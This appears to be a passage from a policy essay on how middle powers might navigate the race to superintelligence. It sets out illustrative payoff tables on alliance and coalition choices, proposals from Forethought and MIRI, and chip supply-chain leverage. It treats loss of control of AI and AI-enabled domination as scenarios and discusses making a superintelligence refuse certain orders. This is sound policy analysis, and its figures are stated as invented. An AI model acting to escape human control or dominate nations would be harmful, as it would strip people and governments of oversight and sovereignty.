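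A middle power that stays neutral still faces most of the dangers of backing a patron. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 70% chance that nobody loses control of AI and an 80% chance that there is no war, whatever the middle power does. The potential patron has a 60% chance of beating its rival. If the country backs the patron, there is a 70% chance that the patron would respect its sovereignty after winning, but only a 10% chance that the rival would. If the country stays neutral, the chance is 40% whichever side wins.

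| | Stays neutral | Allies with a superpower |
|---|---|---|
| No loss of control and no war | 56% | 56% |
| Winner respects its sovereignty | 40% | 46% |
| Country survives with its sovereignty | 22% | 26% |

Taking a side changes the outcome by only about 3.4 percentage points, while halving the risk of losing control, from 30% to 15%, would raise the allied country's figure from 26% to 31%. With these numbers, a middle power should care more about making the race safer than about picking the right side, though a much more trustworthy patron would change that.

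Forethought wants middle powers to work on the second row of the table by pressing for any superintelligence to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty, whoever gives the order. This would not limit how rich the United States could become. If it raised the chance that the winner respected middle powers to 80%, the bottom figure would be 45%, a larger improvement than either of the others.

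This arrangement would be hard to verify. An ally would have to know that the winner could not retrain the system, build another or destroy the data centres it ran on. Forethought compares this to predicting who would win a civil war, and accepts that a truly binding arrangement would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI. Few governments would agree to that, and those worried about losing control of AI should be especially reluctant. Forethought's earlier idea of letting allies destroy American data centres if Washington broke an access deal is easier to understand but hardly more likely to be accepted.

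All of this assumes that superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, the wager matters less. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* also considers the possibility that progress stalls before superintelligence. Middle powers could still lose influence as foreign companies automated their economies, but they would again face the ordinary questions of access and income.

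### A coalition against superintelligence

If middle powers can't win the AI race or rely on its winner, they might try to stop the race. A follow-up proposal would have them start an agreement without either superpower. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and imports of AI services, and penalise anyone pursuing dangerous AI research, first with stricter controls and eventually with full economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once members accounted for at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population.

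Abraham and colleagues' model of a race between two countries suggests how large the penalties would have to be. In the version with low shared harm, accelerating gained a country 0.6 if its rival held back and 1.6 if its rival accelerated too. A penalty above 0.6 on whoever accelerates would turn that prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each country does best to hold back if the other does. A penalty above 1.6 would make holding back best whatever the rival did. The prize for being first rather than second was 8, so the larger penalty equals 20% of the prize. Sanctions might reach that level if the prize were a few years of faster growth, but almost certainly not if a government expected winning to let it dominate the world.

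#### Who pays for the coalition

Every country benefits from a lower risk of disaster, including those that do nothing to reduce it. Suppose there are ten middle powers. Each member gives up 4 and, by making restraint more likely, adds 1 to each of the ten countries' payoffs. In the last column, each member also imposes a penalty of 0.6 on every country outside. The numbers are again assumed.

| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from staying out, with penalties |
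|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3.6 |

Without penalties, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Every country does better by staying out, even though each of the ten would get 6 if they all joined and nothing if none did. Penalties turn it into a stag hunt, in which the remaining countries want to join once six have done so, but no country wants to be among the first. A rule that the agreement takes effect only when enough countries have signed deals with this, because early signatories give up nothing until then.

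The superpowers can change these numbers too. If American or Chinese retaliation raised the cost of membership from 4 to 7, a country would do better outside the coalition even if all nine others had joined (3.6 outside against 3 inside). The coalition would collapse, even though its members would still prefer it to having no coalition. Heavier penalties on outsiders could restore it, but they would also have to apply to countries the coalition hoped to recruit.

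MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a halt to superintelligence development that the United States and China would join from the start. It says monitoring costs are hardest on small countries and are highest at the beginning, when there are more outsiders to watch and fewer members to share the work. Researchers may also move to countries outside the agreement, and companies there may undercut members that obey the rules. MIRI's proposal would give members access to supervised computing power and help with costs, and would bar imports of AI services from outsiders. In the table, these measures correspond to a lower cost of joining and a higher cost of staying out.

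The founders matter because their weight determines how much the penalties hurt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the United States and China the first seats on the council that would run the agreement, on the grounds that no AI agreement can work without them. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, wants Britain to use its G20 presidency to promote safeguards against loss of control, but also thinks Britain needs the support of both countries. Middle powers might persuade or pressure the two into such an agreement, but replacing them would be much harder.

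#### What the chip supply chain can do

Chips are the main reason to think a small group could have any effect. MIRI notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors in a couple of plants, using machines that only ASML supplies. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron dominate the market for the memory these processors need. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* adds that American laboratories depend on Japan for specialty chemicals.

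An ordinary boycott needs many participants, but here a single supplier could do serious damage by refusing to sell. This eases the free-rider problem because the coalition doesn't need everyone, but worsens it because each supplier would prefer that another refuse and suffer the retaliation. The result is a game of chicken, and the suppliers are in a weak position to play it. Taiwan, whose refusal would do the most damage, can hardly risk losing American support against China.

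The suppliers are also moving closer to the United States. Fifteen countries have signed the Pax Silica declaration, an American-led partnership on chip supply chains that, according to the Tribune, is meant to give each member a stake in the others' success. With such ties, Washington and its partners would each lose more by cutting the other off. These ties should therefore help with access more than with restraint.

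Timing weakens the threat further. A refusal to supply new chips would leave existing data centres running, and MIRI expects the stock of chips outside a coalition to shrink only gradually as they wear out and become obsolete. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* expects the superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years, and a threat would give them another reason to hurry, just as American export controls gave China one. The suppliers would also have to refuse both superpowers, because an embargo on the United States alone would help China catch up, and China is already trying to make every part itself.

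Middle powers can't use the same chips to secure both access to frontier AI and restraint in its development. Under Forethought's bargain, they would keep supplying chips to the United States in return for frontier AI, and those chips would help the United States race. The coalition would withhold them to stop the race. Forethought acknowledges that stronger middle powers could either restrain reckless development or add to the competition, and that alerting them to superintelligence might bring it sooner. Before a government uses this leverage, it has to decide which danger it fears more, and it can't get that answer from a payoff table.

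### Which advice follows from a model

Some advice holds for a wide range of values in the models. If a country can keep a fallback without losing access to foreign AI, it should keep that access. A fallback is worth more if it would not fail at the same time as the supply it backs up, which is a reason not to rely on several suppliers under one government. Members of a shared project need to exclude or penalise those that don't contribute, and ensure that a member would lose more by leaving than it would gain from the best offer an outsider is likely to make. A country should threaten only what it would still want to do if the other side did not give in.

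Other advice from the models depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Whether to build a national AI model depends on the chance of a long cut-off and on how good the free alternatives will be. The case for a chokepoint depends on the size of the frontier premium and on how soon others can replace the supplier. The models are still useful here because they show how sure a government has to be. In the first example, building a national AI model is worthwhile only if the country is at least 37.5% likely to lose access, and ministers can debate whether the risk is that high.

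The advice to align with the United States rests mostly on the judgement that future American governments will keep their promises. The advice to form a coalition against superintelligence rests on judgements about how likely disaster is and whether sanctions could outweigh the gains from building it. The 500-billion-dollar model rests on the further judgement that a new organisation answering to many governments could do what rich American companies have found difficult. A government that is unsure of these judgements can start with a joint purchasing agreement, an adapted open-weight model and a written access contract, which are all cheap, and leave the expensive commitments until it knows more. The exception is anything that depends on chip leverage, which will probably weaken the longer a country waits to use it.
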